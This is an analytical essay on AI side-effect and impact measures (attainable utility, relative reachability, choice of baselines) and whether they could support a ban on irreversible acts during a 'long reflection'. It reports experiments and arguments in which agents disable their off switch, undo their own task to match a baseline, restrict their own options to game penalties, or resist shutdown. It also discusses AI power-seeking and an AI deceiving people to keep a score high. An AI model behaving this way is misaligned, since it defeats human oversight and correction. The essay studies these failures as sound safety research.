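In the follow-up study with the coins and boxes, Krakovna and colleagues give a reason for preserving abilities. Side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same surroundings. They model this as a present task and an unknown future task, and reward the agent for leaving the future one achievable. The future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target.

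This is closer to the long reflection than anything else in the side-effects literature. Ord's third phase is a future task that is still unknown, and the long reflection, his second phase, must leave that task achievable.

Rewarding the agent for every achievable task gives it a reason to interfere with other people. If a person is about to eat some sushi, the agent would take it away to keep future tasks involving the sushi possible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far, and let both agents attempt the future task. The first agent gets its reward only when both have finished. If the first agent needs n steps and the idle agent needs n′, the reward is the discount factor γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. A task that the idle agent could never finish earns nothing, so the first agent has no reason to take the sushi.

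In worlds without chance, the reward is lower than the idle agent's γⁿ′ by exactly the loss in relative reachability, so the two methods create the same incentives. The proof that comparison with an idle agent removes the incentive to interfere also covers only worlds without chance. In the sushi world, the agent without this comparison interfered once per episode, and the agent with it never did. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the averages were 0.64 and 0.05 interferences per episode.

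Krakovna and colleagues said their method reduces the problem of defining side effects to the simpler problem of defining possible future tasks. They left open which tasks to include and what probability to give each, and suggested learning this from human feedback. Defining future tasks may not be simpler for a society that has suspended its plans because it doesn't know what is worth doing.

### What followed

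These experiments date from 2019 and 2020. Turner had become less hopeful by the time of an interview for AXRP (2021). He expected that even if AUP let developers reliably limit an AI's impact, competition would push them to set the limit too high. He also thought that a very capable system would do its worst damage by taking power from people, and he was inclined to think that this type of penalty could not cleanly prevent that. His dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), brought the work together and formally defined the side-effects problem.

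Later researchers have mostly reused the form of the penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies it to an agent's beliefs about its situation and ranks it above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the penalty to language-model agents, replacing attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and future tasks both protect only the agent's own options.

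### Ten features and ten goals

AUP scores the invented society with ten features quite differently from relative reachability. Suppose there is no discounting and each feature has one auxiliary goal, which the society can fully achieve while the feature is intact and can't achieve at all once it is gone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses an averaged version of AUP that divides by the number of goals, so each loss adds 0.1 to the penalty. Turner and colleagues' scaled version divides by what the society can still achieve, so each successive loss adds more.

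| Loss | Relative reachability | AUP, averaged | AUP, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.111 |
| Fifth | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| Tenth | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |

Both versions remove the "what the hell effect". A society that has lost nine features still has a strong reason to keep the tenth, and under the scaled version it has the strongest reason of all. (After the tenth loss, the scaled formula divides by zero.)

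These equal scores of 0.1 depend on which goals are on the list, though. Suppose speakers of the minority language persuade the drafters to add ten more goals, such as printing a newspaper in the language, teaching children in it and holding trials in it. Eleven of the twenty goals then depend on the language, so losing it scores 0.55 while losing the stable climate scores 0.05, even though nothing about the society has changed.

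The list of goals can be skewed without bad faith, because people can name many goals that depend on something they know well and few that depend on an ocean current they have never heard of. But once a score decides what is legal, every interest group has a reason to lengthen its part of the list. An actor planning a forbidden act would prefer a list padded with goals that the act doesn't affect.

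### Could chance choose the goals?

Choosing the goals at random would keep lobbyists from controlling the list, and random goals worked in the gridworld experiments. Turner told AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal explanation for why they worked. His informal explanation was that abilities tend to be gained or lost together. An agent that dies can't achieve any goal, and one that moves faster can achieve most goals sooner. The same is true of a civilization, since extinction would end nearly all its abilities, but partial losses are harder to detect.

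A random goal for the ten-feature society gives each of the 1,024 states a random number between 0 and 1. With no discounting, the society can attain the highest number among the states it can still reach. The highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.999 for 1,024 states. After one permanent loss the society can reach 512 states, and the average is 0.998. The best state may well be out of reach, but the best one left is almost as good. After five losses the average is still 0.97, and after all ten it is 0.5.

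Random goals of this kind would detect a total collapse, but they would score the permanent end of free elections at only about a thousandth. More detail would lower that score further, to about a millionth with twenty features instead of ten. Small differences were enough for the gridworld agents because they only had to choose between two routes of slightly different length, but an enforcer would have to detect a difference of a thousandth despite the errors in its own forecasts.

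Random goals work much better if they are built from features instead of states. Each feature would get a random weight between 0 and 1, and the goal's score would be the total weight of the features still intact. Losing one feature would then reduce attainable utility by a tenth on average, about a hundred times as much as when each state gets a random number. The goals would be just as random, but someone would have chosen which features they depend on.

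Turner accepted this point in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast. Filan gave the example of a gas, where people care about temperature and pressure but not the position of every molecule. Turner replied that the auxiliary goals should take the same form as people's actual goals, and agreed that the designers must supply the kinds of variables involved. The SafeLife results also suggest this. When the team replaced the learned goal with a random combination of what the agent saw, the method worked well in the task where new cells appear but only slightly reduced side effects in the other tasks.

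Random weights would also stop the language's speakers from raising its score by adding goals. They would have to ask for more features instead, and would get the same 0.55 if the language were split into eleven features.

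## Describing a civilization as a set of states

Relative reachability needs a list of states, and goals built from features need a list of features. A gridworld's designer has both, because that world contains only a few squares and the objects on them. A civilization has no ready-made list of either, so the drafters of a ban would have to decide when two situations count as different states.

A ban on irreversible acts would be useless if states included every physical detail. In Turner's online discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Filan explained that any computer doing important work gives off heat, which moves air molecules and changes later weather. People waiting for its results also do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. Krakovna added that even doing nothing is irreversible, since every course of events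 leads to its own set of states. If a state includes every particle, every memory or even just the date, no state ever recurs, so every act counts as irreversible.

An enforcer could count only the effects it can predict, which is roughly how people assign responsibility. Krakovna warned that this rule might reward an agent for deliberately causing unpredictable effects.

A very broad description has the opposite fault. If it records only whether humanity survives and whether one ruler controls the world, every other loss scores zero. Krakovna noted that an agent unable to perceive air molecules would ignore them, as people do, but could also fail to notice a poisonous gas.

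### The death of a language at three levels of detail

Suppose a government closes the last school that teaches in a minority language, and the language dies out. The scores below use undiscounted relative reachability to compare closing the school with keeping it open. They also include a trivial act, opening a window in the ministry, for contrast.

The broadest description has three yes-or-no features: whether humanity survives, whether people can remove their rulers, and whether anyone has left the solar system. These give eight possible states, and neither act affects which of them the society can reach.

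The second description is the earlier list of ten features, which includes the language. Closing the school makes half of the 1,024 states unreachable, while opening the window makes none unreachable.

The third description is a diary of the government's next ten yes-or-no decisions. There are 2,047 possible diaries, including the blank one and the unfinished ones. If the government's first decision is to close the school, the 1,023 diaries that begin with keeping it open can never be reached. A first decision about the window would also put 1,023 diaries out of reach.

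| Description | States | Closing the school | Opening the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broad features | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten features | 1,024 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Diary of ten decisions | 2,047 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the ten-feature description distinguishes the death of a language from taking a breath of fresh air. With the diary, a decision's score depends only on how early it comes, so the tenth decision would score about 0.0005 whatever it concerned.

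The score of 0.5 also depends on what counts as an intact language. Almost nobody spoke Hebrew as a first language for well over a thousand years, and then people revived it. If the feature is whether children grow up speaking the language, its death is reversible as long as good recordings survive, and the score is 0. If the feature also includes the accent and idioms of the last native speakers, the score is 0.5.

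A drafter might reasonably prefer the broad description because it doesn't restrict ordinary life, but it would also allow someone to ruin the climate permanently, provided humanity survived. The main argument about what to forbid would take place when people chose which features to include, before anyone calculated a score.

### Splitting features and counting them

Suppose the language's supporters persuade the drafters to split it into five features that a society could lose separately: everyday speech, literature, songs, place names and legal vocabulary. Losing all five leaves only one of their 32 combinations reachable, so the death of the language now scores 0.969. Losing the stable climate, which is still a single feature, scores 0.5.

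Merging features has the opposite effect. If a description lists each of a hundred vases separately, breaking the first one scores 0.5. If it records only how many vases are intact, there are 101 states, and breaking one vase rules out one of them and scores about 0.01. Breaking all hundred scores 0.99. Counting also removes the saturation described earlier, since each broken vase adds the same amount.

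The drawback of using a count is that it treats items as interchangeable. That may be acceptable for factory-made vases. But there are roughly 7,000 living languages, so the death of any one of them would score only about 0.00014, and a government could offset the loss in the count by getting a few families to raise their children in an invented language.

### Learning the weights from people

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests giving weights to states. A society might learn these weights by showing people pairs of possible states, asking which is better, and training a model to predict their answers.

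If all states have equal weight, destroying the last samples of smallpox scores 0.5 if nobody could ever recreate the virus, because half of all states contain smallpox and the society can no longer reach them. People could correct this serious fault by giving those states only 2 per cent of the total weight, which would lower the score to 0.02.

But weights can't make an irrelevant feature harmless. Suppose the description records whether a certain pebble is whole, and nobody cares. People would then give each state with a whole pebble the same weight as the otherwise identical state with a crushed one. States with a whole pebble would have half the total weight, so crushing the pebble would score 0.5. To make that score zero, the drafters would have to leave the pebble out of the description, so that the two versions count as one state. They therefore still need to choose the right features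 before assigning weights.

There are also too many weights to ask people about. Ten features need 1,024 weights and forty need about a trillion, so a model would have to estimate nearly all of them from a small sample of answers. Those answers would also reflect what people value today, which is what people are supposed to examine during the long reflection.

### Is the state of the world the wrong thing to measure?

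Turner thinks researchers went wrong when they began asking how different two states are. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he argues that an event is a big deal when it changes someone's ability to get what they want. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world enormously but matter to no one. Someone who had no idea what anything is made of would care just as much about a $20,000 bonus as someone who knew physics, so the sense that something matters doesn't seem to depend on a detailed description of the world.

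Turner used a similar case against relative reachability. If the state includes every star, permanently rotating a distant, inaccessible shell of the universe makes every state with the old arrangement unreachable. Under this measure, the rotation would score at least as high as ruining the Earth.

The example is a good reason to leave inaccessible stars out of the description, but it doesn't show that states are the wrong thing to measure. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that relative reachability could get much the same benefit from a description made of features people care about.

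Krakovna then worked out when adding detail to the description of states leaves the two measures unchanged. The analysis starts with the broadest description that still separates any two situations people value differently, then adds detail, for instance by distinguishing blue vases from green ones. Attainable utility scores stay the same if the goals still reward a vase of either color, but random goals might reward blue and green vases differently, which would change the scores. Relative reachability scores also stay the same if the targets can be groups of states, such as "any state with a vase". Both measures therefore depend on somebody knowing which differences matter.

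The language example gives the same result. With one goal per feature, the averaged version of AUP gives the school's closure a score of 0 using the three broad features and 0.1 using the ten. With random goals that assign each finished diary a number between 0 and 1, closing the school and opening the window both score about 0.002. Attainable utility changes the problem from choosing states to choosing goals. This helps a little, because a goal such as raising a child in the language can be stated without describing the rest of society.

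Turner accepts that the description must be able to represent what people care about. A reader of the essay objected that the AI would then need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts. Another replied that a partial solution might be enough, because slightly wrong auxiliary goals probably do less damage than a slightly wrong main goal. That is plausible for a robot whose abilities rise and fall together, but a ban that leaves out a goal could permit a catastrophe.

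Turner's preferred answer was to stop an AI from gaining power, which wouldn't require a full account of human values. This suits a machine that might take over, but it wouldn't cover the closure of the language school, which makes nobody more powerful.

People's goals can also refer to things that don't exist. One commenter's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If the measure uses what people believe they can achieve, an AI could keep the score high by deceiving them, but if it uses what they can really achieve, there is nothing to measure for this goal because ghosts don't exist. A society that learns about the world for centuries will presumably find that some of its own goals have this problem.

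### Possibilities nobody has listed

A new technology can expose a gap in a description, as happened with the law of land ownership. Kaj Sotala recounted in a comment on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that landowners once owned the space above their land to an indefinite height. Nobody needed to set a limit until aircraft arrived, and then people revised the concept to suit their other purposes. An AI enforcer that compares itself with stored copies of its original goals could not revise a concept this way unless the drafters had provided for it.

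A feature left off the list can still be protected indirectly. A list written in 1800 wouldn't have mentioned the ozone layer, but it might have included human health and reliable harvests. An enforcer that understood the chemistry could have predicted that destroying the ozone layer would damage both. Leaving out a feature does the most harm when its loss never affects anything on the list.

Possibilities that depend on future inventions are much harder to protect. Suppose people wipe out a frog species whose skin contains a compound that would have cured a disease two centuries later. If no listed state includes the cure, losing it adds nothing to the score. Drafters could instead protect things that many unknown projects are likely to need, such as the number of living species and the remaining supply of raw materials. If they recorded these as amounts, burning a ton of coal would add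 little to the score, while exhausting a resource would add a lot.

They could also let someone add features later. But that power would be easy to abuse, since adding long-lost features lowers the score of the next loss, and the person proposing them might be planning that loss.

### What forty features would cost

Describing a civilization with forty yes-or-no features would be crude, but it would already give 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. Computing the exact form of relative reachability would mean comparing about 10²⁴ pairs of states. A computer comparing a billion billion pairs a second would take two weeks. Each extra feature quadruples the number of pairs, so with fifty features it would take about 40,000 years.

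If every action had only one possible result, an enforcer could search forward from just two states, the one the act would produce and the baseline. But when results are uncertain, the best policy for reaching a target depends on what could happen in every state along the way, so the enforcer would have to solve a separate problem for each of the trillion targets.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* acknowledges that the exact method is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggests using a set of representative states instead. A random sample of 1,000 states would estimate a score of 0.5 to within about three percentage points, but it would almost certainly miss a loss affecting one state in a million, however important that state was. Choosing the sample by hand would protect important states, but only those the drafters thought of.

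Attainable utility takes less computation than reachability, though the amount still grows with the number of goals and the complexity of the world. With either measure, the enforcer must also know what each action leads to, such as whether a society that loses free elections can get them back. More computing power won't provide that knowledge.

### Learning irreversibility from experience

An enforcer might learn this from records of what has happened. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a neural network to give each state a number, h, that tends to rise as time passes. The training maximizes

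J = E[h(next state) − h(present state)]

where E is the average over all the recorded steps. A further term stops h from growing without limit. If two states change into each other equally often, the rises and falls cancel out and both states get the same number. If vases break and never mend, states with more broken vases come later in the records and get higher numbers. The increase in h during a step then serves as a score for how irreversible the step was. The method needs no baseline and no simulator of what would have happened otherwise.

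The team tested the method in a seven-by-seven world with a vase on about half the squares. An agent moved at random and destroyed any vase it stepped on. The team trained the network on 4,096 recordings of 128 steps each. The network's output, h, rose by about the same amount each time a vase broke and stayed level otherwise, so breaking a hundred vases would score about a hundred times as much as breaking one. In the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. When the team penalized large increases in h, an agent in the vase world broke fewer vases but also reached its goal less often.

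It was important to train the network on random movement because purposeful behavior can mislead it. A network trained on recordings from a workshop for kintsugi, the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery, might learn that broken vases naturally become whole, and so classify mending, rather than breaking, as the irreversible step. Rahaman and colleagues call such misleading behavior demonic, after the imaginary demon in physics that reverses the usual direction of change. Human history consists largely of purposeful behavior, and nobody can rerun history with people acting at random.

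Steady trends would also distort the network's scores. When the team added a clock to the state, h began to follow the clock, so every step received some extra score, although the jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. Many features of a society change steadily in one direction, as a clock does. Literacy, for example, has risen for two centuries, so the network could score teaching a child to read as an irreversible act.

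The greatest difficulty is that the events a ban most needs to prevent have rarely or never happened. Records could support a decent estimate for languages, because many have died and very few have come back. But nobody has yet settled another star system or lived under a permanent world government enforced by AI, and human records can't contain an example of human extinction. The network would have to extrapolate to such events, and a low score would offer little reassurance, because Rahaman and colleagues warn that two states can have the same h even when there is no route between them.

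Other methods learn from people's choices. Krakovna mentioned one that infers what people value from how they have already arranged the world. An intact vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been walking around it. The method needs no new human input, but it can identify only things that people could have destroyed and chose not to. The enforcer can't infer from the undisturbed surface of a distant planet that people want to keep it that way, because they haven't been able to disturb it.

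A participant in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* suggested asking people how different two scenarios are instead of which is better. This might work in a divided society, since supporters and opponents of a revolution can agree that it would change a great deal. They might still disagree about which changes were permanent, so the enforcer would need another way to determine permanence.

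### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

In March 2019, Shah wrote that an impact measure would struggle to be objective, safe and useful at once. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one in Shah's sense prevents every catastrophic outcome, and a useful one leaves the AI able to do useful things. Shah expected that an objective and safe measure would have to give up much of its usefulness.

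A measure could be objective and safe but useless. Shah imagined an agent that can earn at most 1 point for its task but loses 2 for doing anything, so it would always do nothing. Similarly, a ban on every act would satisfy anyone who worried only about what people might do, but it would also forbid people to respond to an asteroid.

To show why values matter, Shah supposed that people cared enormously about humans being the best at the board game Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the top human players, would then have been a catastrophe. A measure defined without reference to human values could hardly rule out AlphaGo while allowing other game-playing programs.

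Turner replied that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, while people who lose a game can still switch the program off and win again later. He didn't think people had goals that a single defeat would ruin forever. Shah conceded that the example was extreme. Another participant suggested a more serious goal, never causing extreme suffering. Turner doubted that people hold this goal so absolutely, but agreed that some suffering of this kind would be terrible and that impact measures weren't meant to deal with it. Suffering can't be undone, but if it ends and leaves every future option open, a ban based on either measure would treat it as reversible.

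Turner also asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a low objective impact. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, described a world in which AI makes events move faster and faster until people no longer understand them well enough to steer. He doubted that this would register as a higher impact than the help people wanted from AI. Turner answered that limiting the impact of each AI could at least slow things down. A ban could rely on this only if the limits also applied to the combined effect of many systems.

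Krakovna suggested giving up objectivity and letting the measure depend on human values, as long as designing it is easier than teaching an AI everything people value. She thought a sufficiently broad set of goals might be enough. Filan suspected that choosing the right description would take nearly as much human input as teaching the values directly, which would make the impact measure unnecessary.

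Krakovna's answer is more promising for a society than Filan suggests, because people can agree to keep an option open without agreeing on whether to use it. Someone who wants to settle the galaxy and someone who wants to leave it untouched both have a reason to postpone the decision. Their agreement wouldn't yield a complete list of features, and they could also forbid a short list of acts without describing any states. But they could decide which choices to protect without first settling what is good.

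## Choosing what an act is compared with

The scores for the language school came from comparing closing it with keeping it open. That alternative was obvious, but an enforcer would need a baseline to compare against for every act by every actor. With the wrong baseline, a robot may take food away from a diner or break a vase it has just rescued.

### Three baselines

The walnut tree example shows how the three baselines from the DeepMind experiments differ. Suppose the householder moved in ten years ago, when the tree was half its final height, pruned it every winter, and felled it this morning.

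- The starting-state baseline contains the half-grown tree of ten years ago.
- The inaction baseline contains an overgrown tree pressing on the roof, because in it the householder has never pruned.
- The stepwise inaction baseline contains the pruned tree that stood there yesterday, because it leaves out only the latest action, the felling.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that most research on side effects compares an act with some form of inaction. Only the stepwise inaction baseline separates the effect of felling a tree this morning from the effects of ten years of growth and pruning.

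### Sushi and a vase

The DeepMind team built two gridworlds to show the faults of particular baselines. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square after each of the agent's moves, and a customer eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of moves whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

With the starting-state baseline, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the dish before the customer could eat it. An eaten dish can't be restored, so the penalty counts eating it as damage. The team calls this behavior "interference". With both inaction baselines, the customer also eats the dish in the comparison case, so the agents left it alone. Agents with the unreachability penalty also left it alone under the starting-state baseline, but only because they could never restore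 the exact starting state, so their penalty was at its maximum whatever they did.

In Vase, the conveyor belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Since the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, the inaction baseline contains a broken vase. Many agents lifted the vase off, collected the points and then put it back on the belt to break, which made the world match the baseline again. This is called offsetting. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back.

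The table lists the worlds where each combination failed, including the Box and off-switch worlds described earlier. The team had no off-switch results for the stepwise inaction baseline.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; Vase if discounted | Box |
| Relative reachability | Sushi | Vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses; off switch if counting only losses | none |
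| Attainable utility | Sushi | Vase, at least some of the time; off switch if counting only losses | none |

Someone drafting a ban on permanent losses might choose undiscounted relative reachability and count only losses. With the inaction baseline, this version avoided offsetting because lifting a vase off a conveyor belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty. The agent behaved well in the Sushi, Vase and Box test environments, but it disabled its off switch.

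### Effects that arrive later

In its simplest form, the stepwise inaction baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the act seems harmless. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on its latest step, so the baseline already includes the broken vase.

Inaction rollouts are meant to fix this. The agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing from now on, both from the state its action produced and from the baseline, and compares the two predictions. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent incurs the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

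Turner and colleagues compared the predictions at a single future moment, which misses anything that happens later. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses a weighted average over all future moments:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Here Vₖ is the reachability of a state, or the attainable utility of a goal, after k more steps of doing nothing, and γ is the discount factor. A permanent loss that begins k years from now scores γᵏ times what it would if it began now. In the society with ten features, an act that will end free elections in a century scores about 0.003 if γ is 0.95 a year and 0.495 if γ is 0.9999.

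### Undoing what one has started

In 2020 Krakovna described a problem that rollouts don't solve. An agent has to drive along a straight road, and once it accelerates, doing nothing means coasting through a red light and hitting a pedestrian. With the stepwise inaction baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty for the predicted collision as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the collision is the default, so the agent has no reason to brake and may even incur a penalty for braking. The inaction baseline would compare the collision with what would have happened if the car had never set off, which gives the agent a reason to stop at the light.

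Braking is a form of offsetting, because the agent undoes an effect of its own acceleration. Krakovna concluded that the step-by-step comparison involves a trade-off, because it removes the incentive to put the vase back on the belt but also removes the incentive to prevent delayed harm that the agent has already set in motion.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish good offsetting from bad. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, or the wind may knock over a vase inside. Opening the door was only a means to the task, but an agent shouldn't undo the result it was asked to achieve. If its task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, it shouldn't put the vase back.

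Krakovna proposed returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also make it ignore harm that follows from the work. They also argued that many tasks have no finished state to reward, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown.

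A ban sets no task and gives no reward, so it couldn't use this solution. Suppose a mine will poison an aquifer unless the company seals it when the ore runs out. An enforcer using the stepwise baseline would assess the digging as if the company did nothing afterwards, so it would predict a poisoned aquifer and forbid the mine. If it allowed the mine as an exception, the poisoned aquifer would become the default, and the company could leave the mine unsealed without adding to its score.

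*Low impact agency* suggests a compromise that would suit such cases. The agent chooses a whole plan for a fixed period, and the measure compares that plan with doing nothing for the same period. The company could then apply to dig and seal the mine as one project. Bad offsetting could still occur within the period, and the comparison would miss any harm that came after the period ended. A very long period would also be dangerous, because people come to rely on old changes. Draining a fifty-year-old reservoir, for example, would restore the valley but leave a city without water.

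### Giving up options to avoid a penalty

An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give something up now to restrict its own later choices. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (July 2020) that impact penalties can make an agent behave this way.

In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red one. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red button. A detour takes 46 steps and never comes closer than 7 squares. Each step toward or away from the red button changes how soon the robot could reach it, so each of those steps adds a penalty.

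The robot can also block itself from moving south, toward the red button, for a number of turns, even though it was not going to move south anyway. It takes one penalty for the block. Then it can walk the direct route without further penalties, because its steps no longer affect when it could reach the red button.

Armstrong first made this argument about the stepwise inaction baseline, then extended it to the inaction and starting-state baselines. Under those two, the comparison robot stays where it began, seven steps from the red button. The real robot therefore gains by ensuring it can't reach the button in fewer than seven turns. Changing the baseline doesn't remove the problem, which Armstrong soon traced to how the penalties are calculated. They depend on what the agent could achieve with its best policy, so it can change its penalty by changing which policies are available to it.

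A reader replied that such restrictions can sometimes be welcome. A country that needs to move missiles past a neighbor's border might fit locks that prevent a launch during the journey, which would reassure the neighbor. But a government could also use a restriction to avoid scrutiny. If its power over the courts rose and fell with each coalition, it would incur a penalty every time. Giving up that power forever might incur a smaller total penalty than years of these changes, but a long reflection is supposed to postpone permanent commitments of this kind.

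### A fixed starting date

A ban with a starting-state baseline would compare the world with its state on the day the ban took effect. Records could describe that state, and nobody would have to work out what might have happened otherwise. But an enforcer trying to keep the score low would try to prevent every later change, as the robot did with the sushi. If families stopped teaching their children a language, the enforcer would have a reason to make them continue. *Low impact agency* sets this baseline aside because such stagnation seems undesirable in the real world.

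Some losses have no human cause. As the universe expands, distant galaxies pass beyond the reach of anything that could leave Earth, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about three galaxies are lost this way each year. This is roughly one part in five billion of the region that people could still affect, which contains about 20 billion galaxies. Over the 10,000 years that MacAskill imagined for the long reflection, the loss would be about 30,000 galaxies, or about 0.0002 per cent of the region.

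Ord sees little reason to hurry, since a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even one part in five billion. The figures assume the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the most widely accepted model predicts. If that model is wrong, the limits may not apply.

Relative reachability could make the same loss look enormous. Suppose the description has a yes-or-no feature for each galaxy, recording whether people have settled it. After a year, three of these features can only be "no", so only an eighth of the states are still reachable and the undiscounted score is 0.875. If the description instead records only how many galaxies people have settled, the score is less than a billionth.

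The enforcer could slow this loss only by sending out spacecraft before the galaxies recede too far. A fixed starting date would therefore give it a reason to begin settling space immediately, even though MacAskill lists space settlement among the acts that might need to wait.

If a baseline counts such losses against people, they have no way to comply. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) proposes, as one condition for assigning responsibility, that every group have some way to avoid it. Both inaction baselines meet this condition for the galaxies, because the galaxies recede whether or not anyone acts.

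### What doing nothing would mean

Inaction baselines depend on a definition of doing nothing, or the "no-op". The DeepMind team defines a robot's no-op as having the same effect as switching it off for one step. They admit that this definition can fail when the robot is driving on a winding road, because doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then brings no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that measuring inaction from the start doesn't help if the robot took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

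Many people's work is like driving on that road. If a reactor's operators did nothing, it might melt down, and almost anything else they did would look harmless by comparison. If everyone did nothing, people would begin to starve within weeks.

Measuring inaction from a fixed date could also permanently exempt an actor from the ban. If an agency diverted an extinction-causing asteroid in the ban's first year, its later acts would be compared with a world in which humanity is extinct. None of those acts could leave fewer states reachable than extinction would, so a score that counted only losses would always be zero. The stepwise inaction baseline would end the exemption after the diversion, because the agency's next act would be compared with a world in which it had already diverted the asteroid.

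The enforcer could define doing nothing more narrowly, as one actor leaving out one act while everyone else carries on. This would work for launching a starship, since a day without a launch is an ordinary day. For continuous work, Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy as the baseline, though this takes time and isn't always possible. For example, a ban might use a reactor's operating manual as its baseline.

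*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes another baseline, which Kosoy proposed in 2021 for an agent that can delegate decisions to a human. The agent's actions are compared with what would happen if it always delegated. This could work for an AI enforcer's own actions, but not for the human's.

Actors must not be able to choose their own defaults afterwards. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scheme for pricing the side effects of AI agents. A contract fixes the no-op, the default an act is compared with, in advance, so that an operator who has seen the price can't switch to whichever default makes its act look least harmful. A company that wrote its own reactor manual could also choose a default that favored it, unless someone else approved the manual first.

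### Two actors and one loss

Even a clear no-op doesn't settle what an act should be compared with when several actors contribute to a loss. For example, two companies might each plan to release a fungus that would by itself permanently wipe out the same wild plant. The plant is one of the society's ten features, so its loss scores 0.5.

If both companies release their fungus on the same day, each can point out that the plant would have died anyway. Each company's baseline includes the other's fungus, so both score zero even though the plant is extinct. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* requires that there be no "responsibility voids", but comparing each company's act with its own baseline leaves nobody responsible for the extinction.

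The problem remains if the companies release the fungus on different days, because the rollouts include releases expected later. If the enforcer expects the second company to act next week, the first company's release only brings extinction forward by a week, so it scores almost nothing. When the second company acts, its baseline already includes the loss. The forecasts used to detect delayed effects therefore also let each company argue that a rival would have done it anyway.

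Suppose instead that the plant survives only as seeds in two vaults, and each vault's owner burns the seeds in it. The plant would have survived if either owner had done nothing, so each act scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, twice the loss.

The philosopher Derek Parfit would not have objected to that total. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), he rejected giving each participant a share of a joint result. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends the same view with a case in which two people save two lives together, though neither could have saved anyone alone. On this view, each of them should count two lives saved.

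Shares help a court divide the cost of compensation, but a ban only requires deciding which acts to stop. If both owners get the full score, the enforcer would stop both, even though stopping one would save the plant.

### Joint baselines

One way to fix the fungus case is to assume that nobody else releases a fungus, so each release scores 0.5. This assumption is reasonable because the enforcer intends to stop the other company too.

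The same assumption fails in the vault case. Each owner's fire is compared with a world in which the other vault stays intact, so each fire scores zero, but the plant is lost if both vaults burn on the same day. The enforcer could prevent this by approving one act at a time. It would permit the first owner's fire and refuse the second, because only one vault would remain. This would work if everyone applied in advance, but whoever applied first would keep a freedom that the other owner lost.

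A joint baseline asks what would have happened if a whole group had acted differently. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines this for a group S as

Δ(S) = J(S does its best, others unchanged) − J(what everyone did)

where J is the expected performance of all the agents together. If performance depends only on the plant's survival, Δ is zero for each company taken alone and equals the entire loss for the two together.

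The enforcer still has to choose the group. *A new principle of plural harm* (Jedenheim Edling, 2021) discusses Parfit's example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Fred Astaire is dancing nearby. The man would also have lived if the shooters and Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did him no harm. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the death by all acting differently.

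Sometimes several groups tie for smallest. In another example, a platform kills a hundred miners if two or more people stand on it, and three people do. Any two of them could have saved the miners by staying off, so there are three smallest pairs. Jedenheim Edling considers a revision that accepts every such pair if no smaller group containing one of its members would have been enough. Each of the three people belongs to an accepted pair, so all of them could be held responsible under a ban.

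*Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) argues that the smallest-group analysis of harm rests on a mistake, because if two people hadn't both acted, the most natural assumption is often that one of them still would have. This is a serious objection to a theory of what harm is, but a legal rule can specify what an act is compared with, even if that alternative was never likely.

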